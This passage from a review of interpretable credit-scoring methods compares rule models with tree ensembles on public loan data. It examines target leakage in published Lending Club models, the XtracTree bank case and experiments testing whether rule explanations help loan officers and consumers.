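The scorecard in the first example gave applicants with high utilisation and a missed payment a 29% probability of default, although 40% of the borrowers in that leaf of the tree defaulted. Adding a term for "utilisation above 50% and a missed payment", with a weight of 0.5, raises this probability to 40% without changing any other applicant's score. A loan officer can read the term like any other line of the scorecard. But the rules come from trees grown by PLTR, so they don't describe a forest the lender already has.

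De Lange, de Bock and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Quest for Interpretability and Performance in Credit Scoring*, add smooth curves as well. Their spline-rule ensembles have the general form

z(x) = a₀ + Σ a_k r_k(x) + Σ b_j x_j + Σ s_j(x_j)

where the r_k(x) are rules as in RuleFit, b_j x_j is a straight-line term for feature j, and s_j is a spline, a smooth curve made of short joined pieces. If risk climbs steadily between 20% and 90% utilisation, rules alone need a staircase of thresholds to follow it, and one spline is enough. That fits a result in *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring*, a conference abstract of the same work: the method did particularly well on data with many numeric features. It beat traditional interpretable models and competed well with the strongest complex ones. The price is that a curve has no threshold. To tell a customer what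 level of utilisation would have been acceptable, the lender has to hold the other features fixed and find where the score crosses the cut-off.

De Lange and colleagues also found that rules from boosting generally did better than rules from random forests or from bagging, which grows trees on random samples of the loans without restricting the features at each split. A plausible reason is that each boosted tree is trained to correct the errors of earlier trees, so the rules overlap less.

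Another design keeps the scorecard but leaves the correction as boosted trees. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, tested it on a Taiwanese credit file. Its AUC was 0.776, 0.057 above logistic regression and 0.001 above XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program. They measured the scorecard's share of each prediction as p/(p + |c|), where p is the scorecard's probability and c is the trees' correction. With p = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the share is 67%, and they class the prediction as driven by machine learning. With p = 0.9 and the same correction, the share is 90%, which they class as fully interpretable. Only 6.3% of the test borrowers reached that level, so someone would still have to explain the trees for the other 94%.

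### A comparison on Lending Club loans

The most complete results for rule models in credit come from a master's thesis, Suleri's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Credit Scoring* (2023). It used 2.7 million loans from Lending Club, a US online lending platform, with 32 features that included economic data for each state. About 8% of the loans had defaulted. Suleri randomly discarded loans that had not defaulted until defaults made up half of the data, then drew five samples of 5,000 loans, each split into 3,000 for fitting the models, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for testing.

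Suleri held every rule model to the same complexity as the logistic regression. RUX, in the table, picks rules from a trained ensemble by linear programming and can penalize longer rules more heavily.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| RUX, rules from a random forest | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression | 0.757 |
| RuleFit, rules from a random forest | 0.806 |
| RuleFit, rules from AdaBoost | 0.811 |
| PLTR | 0.813 |
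| RUX, rules from AdaBoost | 0.817 |
| Suleri's best variant of PLTR | 0.832 |
| Random forest | 0.872 |
| XGBoost | 0.879 |

PLTR closed about half of the gap between logistic regression and the forest, and Suleri's variant closed about two-thirds. Rules from boosting again did better than rules from a forest, although neither difference was statistically significant.

The most important feature in PLTR was the grade that Lending Club had given the loan. The next two were rules. One raised the predicted risk if monthly inflation was above 0.18 and up to 0.55 percentage points. The other lowered it if the logarithm of the state's number of internet users was between 15.09 and 15.10, or about 3.58 to 3.61 million people. This second rule covered 46% of the loans, but states so close in size could hardly account for nearly half of the borrowers. Suleri suspects that the rule stands in for something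 missing from the data, which do not record the borrower's state. A validator would probably reject the rule, and could do so because it is written as a rule.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should not be explaining forests at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation can't match a complex model perfectly, because one that did would be the model and make the original unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model only 90% of the time, a reader can trust neither the explanation nor the model. An explanation may also reach the same predictions through different features, as in the earlier example where a rule about income imitated a forest that used only loan size. Anyone looking for faults also has to check two models instead of one.

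If ten rules extracted from a forest predict default as well as the forest does, the lender should use them instead of the forest. If they predict less well, they leave out something the forest uses, and customers who receive them as reasons for a credit decision are misinformed.

Rudin finds little difference between complex and simple models when features are structured and meaningful, as they are in credit files, and analysts have prepared the data properly. She had not found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, and her own projects included financial risk assessment. She therefore considers a mandate that would forbid black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, puts the burden on the deployer to prove that no such model exists.

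The dilemma is sound for a rule set that stands in for a whole forest, but one half depends on the rules' accuracy and the other on how often they agree with the forest. Suppose the rules and the forest are each right about 72% of borrowers. If they make the same mistakes, they always agree. If their mistakes never coincide, they disagree on 28% + 28% = 56% of borrowers. Equal accuracy is therefore a good reason to switch to the rules, but it doesn't justify offering them as an explanation of the forest.

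Sufficient reasons of the sort that Izza and Marques-Silva compute avoid the dilemma. Each one is exactly true of the forest's decision on one applicant, but it can't replace the forest because it covers only that applicant and others who match it. A lender that keeps its forest can explain its decisions correctly this way, but without the readable overview that a risk committee would want.

### The home-equity test

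The FICO contest data favour Rudin. They describe about 10,000 applicants for home equity lines of credit, which borrowers secure on their homes, and record whether each fell at least 90 days behind within two years. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *TED*, report the winning entry, from IBM Research. It predicts good repayment for anyone who meets either of these rules:

| Rule | Satisfactory accounts | External risk estimate | Card utilisation |
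|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 or more | 70 or more | 63% or less |
| 2 | 22 or fewer | 76 or more | 78% or less |

The two rules were right 72% of the time. Vidal and colleagues' forest of ten shallow trees reached 69.7% on the same data, but with different test samples and with features grouped into bands, so a larger forest might do somewhat better. Both scores are old. Hind and colleagues also trained a forest that was 99.2% accurate, but on outcomes they had altered to agree with the rules, so that figure does not measure how predictable the borrowers were.

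The rules have only six conditions, so a reviewer can find a fault in a few minutes. Rule 2 predicts good repayment for an applicant with 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 80 and 70% utilisation. If the applicant opens one more account and keeps it in good order, rule 2 no longer applies and rule 1 fails because utilisation is above 63%, so a better record turns an approval into a decline. A forest of 500 trees might behave the same way in many places without anybody noticing, which is much of Rudin's argument.

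The rules also rely on an external risk estimate that comes from another assessment. An applicant who fails because the estimate is 68 cannot learn from the rules why it is 68.

Different small models can also perform almost equally well on the same data. In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020), the same rule-learning method produced different rules for these data. They were 71% accurate and included a condition on the average age of the applicant's accounts, which the winning entry lacked. A lender that uses rules instead of a forest avoids the risk of misdescribing the forest, but the reason it gives an applicant with young accounts could still depend on which of two nearly equal models it picked.

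### The Lending Club test

*An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained a rule model on 100,000 randomly selected Lending Club loans. The model is a neural network whose weights for selecting conditions are all 0 or 1, so it converts exactly into if-then rules. Its AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.924 for a random forest, 0.926 for XGBoost and 0.731 for a single decision tree.

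But one of the 20 features was the amount of the last payment, which doesn't exist when someone applies. A borrower who clears a loan early often makes one large final payment, so this feature can reveal the outcome, a problem known as target leakage. Simple and complex models can both use a feature that reveals much of the outcome, which brings their scores close together, so the near-equal scores here are poor support for Rudin. The single tree's low score is also poor evidence, because the tree ran on default settings, which usually let it grow until it overfits its training sample.

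Suleri's comparison is evidence against her position, since the forest scored 0.04 higher than the best rule model, but the comparison has problems. One feature records whether the borrower has a payment plan, which a lender would normally set up after repayment trouble begins. The outcome was 1 for default and 0 for everything else, which seems to count loans still in progress as good ones. A loan made in 2019 had little time to default before the data ended, and a model could infer each loan's age from features such as inflation, which change from month to month. The forest may be ahead because it uses such clues better than ten rules can.

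*AI‐Driven Credit‐Risk Stratification for Banking* (2026) shows how large the effect of leakage can be. The study sorted loans into three risk tiers. Without the columns that define the tiers, tree ensembles were the most accurate models, at 0.86 on Taiwanese data and 0.70 on Lending Club data. With those columns included, the ensembles scored 1.000 on the Taiwanese data. The study compared the ensembles with logistic regression and a neural network, but not with a short rule model. It is still an open question whether ten rules can match a forest on Lending Club loans using only what the platform knew on the day of the application.

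### Reasons to keep the forest

Lenders with large portfolios can reply that their forests predict better. In the same 2026 benchmark, logistic regression was the best model on the small German file, but the ensembles did better on the two larger ones. An ensemble needs many examples to learn which combinations of features matter, so a benchmark of a few thousand loans can make a short model look better than it would at a bank with a million customers. Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites estimates that better predictions from machine learning could cut the capital that banks must hold against losses by 12.4% to 17%, so a bank is unlikely to give up an ensemble for readability alone.

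Rudin argues that analysts can recover much of the difference by preparing the data well, and Suleri's table partly supports this. With a few thresholds and combinations, a model no more complex than the logistic regression achieved at least half of the forest's advantage. Rudin also accepts that complex models are useful for discovering patterns. Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, similarly use information from ensembles to build short trees for loan decisions, so the complex model helps with the design but doesn't make the decisions.

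The other reply is that the forest is already in use. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* puts the share of European banks that used AI for credit scoring in November 2024 at 54%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the ECB's count of systems in production at large banks, and it may include trials and models that run alongside older ones. The same paper describes logistic regression and related models as still dominant for estimating the probability of default. But at a lender that does use a forest, a customer declined last month has a claim to the reasons for that decision, and switching to a simpler model next year won't supply them.

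For future decisions, Rudin's weaker proposal is easier to adopt. Under it, anyone who introduces a black box should report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. A lender that has extracted a short rule set already has most of what it needs for this comparison. It can test the rules on recent loans as if they were the lending model and show its risk committee how much more accurate the forest is. If the difference is close to zero, the committee has little reason to keep the forest.

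### What public loan data leave out

Public loan datasets are a poor substitute for a lender's own portfolio. Chen and colleagues chose Lending Club data because they considered most public datasets old and small. Their file had 1,048,575 records, exactly the number of rows an Excel sheet can hold below the header. It was probably cut off at that limit, since Suleri had 2.7 million loans for a similar period.

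Half of the loans in Suleri's samples were defaults by design, far more than in the full Lending Club file, so models trained on them overstate the probability of default. Ranking measures such as AUC are still valid, but a cut-off on the predicted probability no longer corresponds to the same true risk. If the true default rate is 8%, a model trained on equal numbers of defaults and other loans overstates the odds of default by a factor of 0.92/0.08, or 11.5. A 12% cut-off then corresponds to a score of about 61%. A rule that predicts default for groups with a default rate above 50% in such a sample therefore marks every group whose true risk is above the 8% average.

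Loan data include repayment outcomes only for applicants whom an earlier model or officer accepted, because a lender doesn't know whether a declined applicant would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 applicants have utilisation above 60%. Of these, 800 have low incomes and would default 30% of the time, and 200 have high incomes and would default 5% of the time, so the overall default rate would be 25%. If the lender accepted only the 200, the default rate for high utilisation in its records would be 5%. If its other borrowers defaulted 8% of the time, a tree trained on those records would predict that high utilisation lowers risk. A rule that faithfully reproduced the tree would therefore underestimate the risk for low-income applicants with high utilisation.

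The FICO data record whether borrowers paid late, but not which applicants a lender turned down. An explanation of a decline usually compares the applicant with people who passed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) examines how that comparison changes when the repayment data cover only accounts that the lender opened.

Some columns are known at the time of the loan decision but still make bad reasons for it. The data used by Suleri and by Chen and colleagues both included Lending Club's grade and interest rate, which reflect the platform's own view of the borrower's risk. A rule that predicts default for grade D or worse works well because the grade already comes from an earlier risk model. A complaints handler who passed that rule on to a customer would be giving a circular explanation, since the grade is itself the lender's judgment that the customer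 is risky.

Public loan data also leave out whole groups of borrowers. Kanziga and colleagues wanted to study lending in East Africa but found no public African data that recorded both default and characteristics such as gender and education, so they predicted whether people had a bank account instead. In those data, the predictions that relied most on boosted trees were 18 percentage points more common for rural than for urban respondents, and 32 points more common for people with at most primary education than for those with more. If the same pattern held for loans, explanations would be hardest to produce for the applicants with the thinnest records.

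## A bank's account of using extracted rules

Few lenders have described what happened when they put extracted rules through their own approval process. The most detailed account is *XtracTree* (Charlier and Makarenkov, 2021), which presents a program of the same name that rewrites a tree ensemble as if-then code. Charlier worked at the National Bank of Canada and Makarenkov at the Université du Québec à Montréal. The bank's AI teams used the program in several projects. Because the bank's data are confidential, the paper demonstrates the program on public Lending Club loans. Readers can check the rules it prints, but not its claims about the bank.

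### From the business line to the regulator

Charlier and Makarenkov describe how a new model is developed and approved at a retail bank. A business line, such as credit cards, first agrees with the AI team on the model's objectives, data and end product, and the legal team approves the data. The AI team then builds the model and hands it to the bank's validation department, which passes the details to the regulator. The business line can use the model once the regulator approves it. For models that affect credit risk, the process can take more than three years.

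Regulators and validators kept asking the AI team how to explain a model to people who know nothing about machine learning. The bank responded by converting the trained model into rules and submitting only the rules. Engineers then put the same rules into production, so validators examine the code that will score customers. Plain if-then statements also run almost anywhere, including in an Excel file that a business line can manage itself. Converting the model would be useful to a bank even if nobody learned anything from reading the rules.

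Charlier and Makarenkov write that they imitate the "champion" machine-learning model with a random forest or a single tree, and extract the rules from that surrogate. The rules match the surrogate exactly, but the surrogate only approximates the champion. This does no harm if the bank uses the rules to make lending decisions, because the rules are then the model. If the champion still made the decisions, validators would be approving rules that describe the surrogate instead of the model in use.

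### Trees written as lines of code

XtracTree uses the exact conversion described earlier, starting from the table of nodes that the software stores for each tree. It writes one line of code per node rather than one long rule per leaf. A line for an inner node tests one feature and gives the number of the next node, and a line for a leaf returns a probability. To score a client, a computer starts at node 0 and follows the numbers until it reaches a leaf. For a forest, it repeats this for every tree and combines the results.

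In the published outline of that last step, the program adds the trees' probabilities but never divides by the number of trees, so five trees that each returned 0.30 would give a "probability" of 1.5. The actual code presumably divides, since the reported scores match the forest's.

For the demonstration, Charlier and Makarenkov used a file of 890,000 Lending Club loans with 75 features. They kept only loans that borrowers had paid in full or that the lender had written off as a loss, and trained on 70% of them. They fitted a single tree with at most ten leaves and a forest of five trees with a maximum depth of ten. They chose these settings to keep the output easy to follow, and acknowledge that a deeper model could predict better but be harder for a non-expert to understand.

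Even this forest may be too large to read. A tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves and take 2,047 lines of code, so five of them could take more than 10,000 lines. The forest rules in the paper come from three trees with four leaves each, or 21 lines in all, so they evidently belong to a much smaller forest than the one described.

The single tree is complete. Written as path rules, with the column names translated, it looks like this:

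| Conditions | Probability of default |
|---|---|
| Recoveries above $0.005 | 1.000 |
| No recoveries; last payment above $1,214.60 | 0.003 |
| Utilisation at most 0.5%; 36-month loan; principal repaid at most $999.93 | 0.994 |
| Utilisation at most 0.5%; 36-month loan; principal repaid above $999.93 | 0.060 |
| Utilisation at most 0.5%; 60-month loan; last payment at most $223.82 | 0.086 |
| Utilisation at most 0.5%; 60-month loan; last payment above $223.82 | 0.559 |
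| Utilisation above 0.5%; total paid at most $10,010.35; loan at most $9,012.50 | 0.311 |
| Utilisation above 0.5%; total paid at most $10,010.35; loan above $9,012.50 | 0.996 |
| Utilisation above 0.5%; total paid above $10,010.35; principal repaid at most $8,999.73 | 0.904 |
| Utilisation above 0.5%; total paid above $10,010.35; principal repaid above $8,999.73 | 0.096 |

The last eight rules also require zero recoveries and a last payment of at most $1,214.60. Utilisation here covers all of a borrower's accounts, not only cards.

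### Payments that have not happened yet

The first rule should trouble anyone who knows lending. It uses recoveries, which RDocumentation's *lendingclub*, a reference page for the data, defines as the gross amount recovered after a charge-off. A charge-off means the lender has written the loan off, so the rule gives a 100% probability of default to loans that have already defaulted.

Six of the tree's nine splits test recoveries or payments, which don't exist when someone applies. Chen and colleagues' model, which used the last payment, also had this target leakage, but here it goes much further. The rule with a probability of 0.996 covers loans of more than $9,012.50 on which the borrower paid back no more than $10,010.35 in total. If someone borrowed $15,000 and paid back $8,000, those two amounts already show that they have not repaid the loan, so the rule isn't forecasting anything.

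Charlier and Makarenkov don't mention any of this and describe the rules as predicting whether a new client will default. For a new client, recoveries, last payment, total paid and principal repaid are all zero, so only four of the ten leaves can apply. With utilisation above 0.5%, the probability of default is 31.1% for a loan of up to $9,012.50 and 99.6% for a larger one. With utilisation of 0.5% or less, it is 99.4% for a 36-month loan and 8.6% for a 60-month one. A lender with a 12% cut-off would approve only 60-month loans to applicants with utilisation of 0.5% or less.

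The utilisation threshold of 0.5 is also odd, because utilisation is a percentage in these data (one client in the paper has 92) and few borrowers with open accounts would be below 0.5%. The split may separate loans with no recorded utilisation, which the software had filled in as zero, from all the others.

The leak was already known three years earlier, when Namvar, Siami and colleagues (2018) listed the Lending Club columns that a model should not use in *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment*. They also noted that few studies of the data took the problem into account. Their list includes the funded amount and every payment column in the tree, which makes seven of the nine splits suspect.

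Of the published credit models covered here, this one best shows what extracted rules let a non-expert catch. The usual statistical checks would have missed the fault, because the rules' fidelity to the tree is perfect and accuracy on held-back loans, which also have payment records, would look excellent. A ranking of important features would at least have drawn a reviewer's attention to recoveries, so rules are not the only way to find the fault. But the rule also gives a threshold of half a cent and a probability of exactly 1, which a loan officer can recognize as suspicious without any statistics.

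Automatic screening is a weak substitute for such a reader. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, assembled 19 public credit data sets and at first removed any column that predicted default on its own with an AUC above 0.95. On loans from the lending platform Bondora, this caught only one of the 31 columns that the lender could not have known in advance. Together, the other 30 predicted default perfectly (AUC 1.000), while the 46 legitimate features reached an AUC of 0.768. They now check whether the lender could have known each column's value when scoring the application. A complaints handler can do the same for each condition in a rule.

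That reader would miss some leaks. In a set of US small-business loans, Liashkov and colleagues found a default rate of 3.6% when the recorded term was a whole number of years and 87.7% otherwise, because loans that ran their full course had terms in multiples of 12 months. A rule about a loan's term looks reasonable, and the leak would not be apparent from its wording.

Researchers also disagree about which features count as known when the decision is made. *A comparative study on machine learning models combining with outlier detection* (2021) kept only the Lending Club features that an investor could see before funding a loan, which cut 151 columns to 24, including the interest rate. Namvar and colleagues excluded both the rate and the platform's grade. An investor choosing among listed loans sees the rate, but a lender deciding whether to accept an applicant may not have set it yet, so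 the right choice depends on whose decision the model supports.

Removing the leaks makes default much harder to predict. On a cleaned Lending Club table, Liashkov and colleagues got an AUC of 0.696 from logistic regression and 0.686 from gradient boosting, both untuned. Chen and colleagues' best models, which used the last payment as a feature, had AUCs of about 0.92.

This doesn't show that the National Bank's own models have leaks, since the bank presumably takes more care with its own data than with a demonstration. But printing readable rules doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them critically. The preprint record for *XtracTree* (2020) lists two revisions between April 2020 and August 2021, and the final version has recoveries at the top of the tree.

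### What one client would learn

Charlier and Makarenkov also want to answer clients who ask why the bank declined them. A separate function traces one client through every tree and lists the conditions met on the way, with the client's own values, ordered by each feature's importance to the model. For a group, such as a family, it lists only the conditions that all members share. That could easily remove the reason for the decision, such as a recent missed payment by only one spouse.

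The single-tree example can't explain why an applicant was declined, because its client already had a loan. The client had borrowed $7,200, had paid back $2,349.84 so far and had last paid $235.42. The five listed conditions lead to a leaf with a default probability of 0.311. But the data included only loans that had ended in full repayment or a charge-off, and $2,349.84 would not have repaid this one in full. If the loan had ended, the client must have defaulted, and the tree failed to predict it.

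The translation into business language makes the leak harder to spot. The list for the single tree labels recoveries "Recovery fee under collection". The list for the forest uses the same label for a different column, the fee for collecting on a charged-off loan. A business user would not learn from the label in either list that the amount can arise only after a default.

The forest example shows more clearly what a list of conditions leaves out. It has six conditions, two from each of the three printed trees. The client's path ends at leaves with probabilities of 0.032, 0.073 and 0.062, which average about 0.056. The list contains neither the three probabilities nor the average. The printed trees make it possible to work out what each condition did:

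| Condition on the client's list | Tree's output | Output if the condition were false |
|---|---|---|
| 7 revolving accounts with a balance (above 5.5) | 0.032 | 0.052 |
| Collection fee of $0 (at most $0.156) | 0.032 | 0.333 |
| 19 revolving accounts (above 0.5) | 0.073 | 0.042 or 0.083 |
| Monthly payment of $496.90 (above $251.60) | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| $5,703 unused on bank cards (at most $9,012.50) | 0.062 | 0.040 or 0.089 |
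| 13 months since newest account (above 9.5) | 0.062 | 0.078 |

Three of the conditions lowered the client's risk. Only the monthly payment clearly raised it, and reducing the payment to $251.60 would bring the average down to 0.049. The effects of the other two conditions depend on the loan's term, which isn't on the list because the client's path never tested it. With more than $9,012.50 unused on their cards, the client's average would fall to 0.048 for a 36-month loan but rise to 0.065 for a 60-month one.

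A client who got this list would see six facts about themselves, with nothing to show which three counted in their favour. They might reasonably conclude that the bank objected to their seven accounts with a balance, although in this forest that helped them, and a complaints handler with only the list could not correct them. Adding each tree's output, and what it would have been on the other side of the threshold, would fix most of this, and the program already has those numbers. A larger forest would also make the list longer, since a hundred trees of depth six would put up to 600 conditions on it, though some would repeat.

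### Results that do not add up

Charlier and Makarenkov compared the rules' probabilities with the original models' for six clients per model and found no difference, which is to be expected because the conversion is exact by construction. Comparing them on every test loan and reporting the largest gap would have been a stronger check and hardly more work.

Several of the published numbers contradict each other, however. The text uses 1 for a loan paid in full and 0 for a charged-off loan, but a caption reverses this. The tree gives loans with recoveries a probability of 1, so 1 must mean default in the tree. The coding is less clear in the forest, where the leaf for loans with a collection fee has a probability of 0.333. Lenders charge that fee only after a charge-off, so the probability should be 1 if 1 means default and 0 if 1 means paid in full.

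The table of summary statistics has the same seven values for the tree and the forest, although the authors stress that the two models' probabilities differ. It also gives a mean of 0.003, equal to the minimum, which is possible only if every value is the same, yet the standard deviation is 0.363. Probabilities with that standard deviation must have a mean of at least 0.156, which suggests that about 16% or more of the tree's loans had defaulted. But the leaves of one of the forest's trees run only from 0.042 to 0.083, so the default rate in its data must be in that range. The tree and the printed forest probably learned from different sets of loans.

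The forest's scores don't fit its printed rules either. Even if the forest had two more trees that the paper omits, its average could not be below 0.023 or above about 0.50. Three of the six clients have scores outside that range, two of 1.000 and one of 0.009.

These look like mistakes in assembling a short workshop paper, and they don't cast doubt on the conversion. Charlier and Makarenkov have published the code and experiment scripts for *Extract Tree from Bagging Classifiers*, so someone could trace where each number came from. Even without the code, a reader can find most of the mistakes with the printed rules and a calculator, which would be hopeless with an ordinary forest.

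### The 50% saving

The bank's main result is a saving of up to 50%, but it isn't clear whether this is a saving in work or in elapsed time. The published abstract refers to the man-days needed to put AI into production, while the preprint's abstract and the body of the paper refer to delivery time. According to the conclusion, the bank *increased* delivery time by up to 50%, which must be a slip. If a three-year project contains 300 days of work and is otherwise waiting for approvals, halving the work might not bring the launch forward by much.

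Charlier and Makarenkov describe no comparison behind the figure. They don't report how many projects it covers, how long similar projects took before, or whether the later models were simpler. Because the figure is stated as "up to", it is the best case rather than the typical one. Some of the saving may come from running the same code on every platform, which doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model.

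They also didn't test readers, so there is no evidence that validators understood the rules better or found more faults. Faster approval could mean that validators checked less carefully. OSFI, Canada's bank supervisor, cautions in *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does* that knowing how a model works may not be enough to trust it, because accuracy and freedom from bias matter too. The Lending Club tree, for example, is easy to follow but useless for lending.

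### Scotiabank's scorecards and other accounts

The National Bank seems not to have published a follow-up paper. Scotiabank, another Canadian bank, has described limiting a model's complexity while building it instead of extracting rules afterwards. In *AI Scorekeeper*, a post on the blog of the chip maker NVIDIA, Ashley interviews Paul Edwards, who led a group of data scientists at Scotiabank. Edwards thought that as a model became more accurate, it would at some point become too big to explain to his boss or a regulator. His team used boosting to build a scorecard one question at a time, and stopped when another question would make it too complex to explain or would not improve it.

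Boosting can produce a scorecard if each tree tests only one feature. Suppose one tree adds 0.3 to the running total for utilisation above 50%, and a later one adds 0.2 for utilisation above 80%. Together they give 0 points up to 50%, 0.3 from there to 80%, and 0.5 above that. Hundreds of such trees still reduce to one short table per feature, listing every threshold. However, no row can combine two features, such as high utilisation with a missed payment.

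Edwards reported an improvement of "a few percent" over the bank's traditional scorecards, worth millions of dollars across all its applicants. NVIDIA had an interest in the story because its hardware made building the scorecards six times faster.

A second Scotiabank account, Fields Institute's *Use of AI for Retail Credit Adjudication Models*, is the abstract of a talk by the bank's retail modelling team. It describes how the team chose an ensemble method for one lending portfolio and modified it heavily to keep it interpretable, with little loss of predictive power. It reports up to 70% more predictive power and an extension to other portfolios. The abstract doesn't explain the modification. The team also added new data sources at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the ensemble.

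The 70% increase may also be smaller than it sounds. Credit analysts often measure predictive power by the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. If the increase was in Gini, it could be a rise from 0.30 to 0.51, which is a rise in AUC from 0.65 to about 0.76.

Neither bank describes a case in which a validator, loan officer or complaints handler read a model's rules and found a fault. Banks have little reason to publish such a case, since it would mean admitting that a faulty model had reached validation.

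## Experiments with people who read the rules

Charlier and Makarenkov did not test whether people could understand XtracTree's rules, but other researchers have shown rules to loan officers, consumers and paid online volunteers. Their studies measured several different things. For example, someone may like the rule "if a debt collector opened an account against the applicant in the past two years, decline" because it is short (preference) and may correctly work out what it means for a given applicant (comprehension), but may still overlook an applicant whom it treats wrongly (detecting model errors) and choose loans no better with it than without it (better decisions).

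### Loan decisions with and without rules

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, came closest to testing whether rules help non-experts decide on loans. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on most of a public file of 614 loan applications with 11 features. The forest correctly classified 83% of the applications they had held back. They then recruited 288 people online. Each person practised on eight applications with feedback, then accepted or rejected eight more without it, and earned £0.12 for every answer that matched the "accept" or "reject" recorded in the file.

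The experiment had six groups of about 48 participants. One group saw only the application. Another also saw the forest's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy on the test data. The other four groups each saw all of this plus a different kind of explanation: three similar past applications, a bar chart of how much each feature contributed (Shapley values), an if-then rule, and three counterfactuals.

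Cau and Spano required a p-value below 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and no explanation style met that threshold for better accuracy. Feature contributions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4 (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals by about 1.5 (p = 0.015). Rules had no detectable effect even at the usual threshold of 0.05. With about 384 decisions per group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

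Counterfactuals look more promising in a later, exploratory analysis. Cau and Spano estimate that they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.4 when the forest was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. If that holds up, counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice. The paper also reports that they increased agreement with the forest when it was right, but that their benefit for accuracy shrank in those cases. These two findings seem to conflict, since agreeing with a correct prediction is the same as answering correctly. Participants found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than feature contributions, so a lender that chose its explanations by asking customers what they liked could easily pick the wrong one.

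Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve complained that they were hard to understand or gave no reasoning. One objected that some rules contained more information than others, which made the choice harder. Participants had little experience of lending, averaging 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the results are better evidence about declined applicants than about loan officers. People who enjoy effortful thinking did no better with explanations than people who don't.

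### How Anchors writes a rule

The rules in this experiment did not come from the forest's trees. Cau and Spano used Anchors, which works only with a model's inputs and outputs and so can explain any model. It builds a rule for one applicant at a time:

1. Start with an empty rule and list conditions that the applicant meets.
2. For each condition, generate many variants of the applicant that still meet it but have different values for the other features.
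3. Run the model on the variants and estimate how often its prediction stays the same.
4. Keep the most promising conditions and try adding more, until the estimate reaches a set level, which was 95% in this study.
5. Among the rules that reach that level, choose the one with the highest coverage.

The three-tree forest declines the applicant with U = 55, D = 38 and M = 18. Suppose Anchors tries the rule "U above 50, M at most 24". The forest declines everyone who meets these conditions, except people with U of at most 60, D of at most 35 and M above 12, who score 0.130. If 4% of the variants are exceptions, the rule is right for 96% of them, and Anchors can stop because it tolerates 5% errors. The rule omits debt-to-income, even though cutting D to 35 would get this applicant approved.

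Anchors also reports each rule's fidelity, under the name "precision". Cau and Spano showed this number beside the rule and explained it to participants, but it is easy to misread as the chance that the prediction is right. The forest was wrong about three of the eight applications in the main session, and Anchors can explain a wrong prediction as neatly as a right one. The rules did not help, perhaps because nothing in them showed participants which predictions to doubt.

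### Seven loan officers in Malta

Demajo, Vella and Dingli (2021), in *An Explanation Framework for Interpretable Credit Scoring*, tested explanations on people who work in lending. They trained a gradient-boosted model on the FICO home-equity data and another on Lending Club loans, and explained them in three ways:

- Global rules came from a small surrogate tree built on the model's Shapley values. It gave eight rules of three conditions each, with a fidelity of 90% on the home-equity data and 97% on Lending Club.
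- Local rules came from Anchors.
- Examples were two past applications similar to the one in question.

On the home-equity data, Anchors produced rules with 35 conditions on average, and each rule applied only to the applicant it was built for, even when Demajo and colleagues lowered the required level from 90% to 50%. They therefore searched each rule for the shortest part that still held for that applicant, which reduced the average to four conditions. They report 100% fidelity for the short rules, but they checked each rule only against the applicant it explains, so other people who meet the same conditions may get a different prediction.

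They then interviewed seven loan or risk officers at Maltese banks, for about an hour each, using the home-equity data. All seven correctly worked out the model's prediction from the global explanation, which tested their understanding directly, though with few participants. Six of the seven preferred the global explanation as a tree rather than as a list of rules. The officers rated how well each explanation clarified the prediction, giving the global one an average of 4.4 out of 5, the local rules 4.1 and the examples 3.3. Most liked the local rules best overall. Two objected to comparing applicants at all, saying that every case is different.

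All seven officers also agreed with the model's decision whichever explanation they saw. Demajo and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations were correct and easy to understand. But the officers could see the model's decision before making their own and did not know the data well, so they might have agreed just as readily with a wrong decision. The study also had no comparison group without explanations.

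The paper's claim that the global explanation increased the officers' trust in machine learning by an average of 74% is based on a total rating of 26 out of a possible 35 points, or an average of 3.7 out of 5. Nobody measured trust before and after, so the result does not establish an increase.

### A rule can make an error harder to see

The FCA's experiment is much larger and isolates the effect of adding a rule. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine that they had applied for a credit card. Each participant saw five applications in turn, with the applicant's profile, the lender's decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had contributed to it. They could accept or challenge each decision, and they earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right, and three were wrongful rejections.

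The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants and the source of each item. A second group saw only the features the algorithm had used, with their importance and the direction of their effect. A third saw those features with the averages and sources added. The fourth saw all of this plus the decision rule, so the difference between the last two groups is the effect of the rule. The table shows how many participants judged each case correctly.

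| Case | All the data (control) | Features used, with averages and sources | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Rejection based on wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Rejection that relies too much on one feature | 77% | 71% | 59% |
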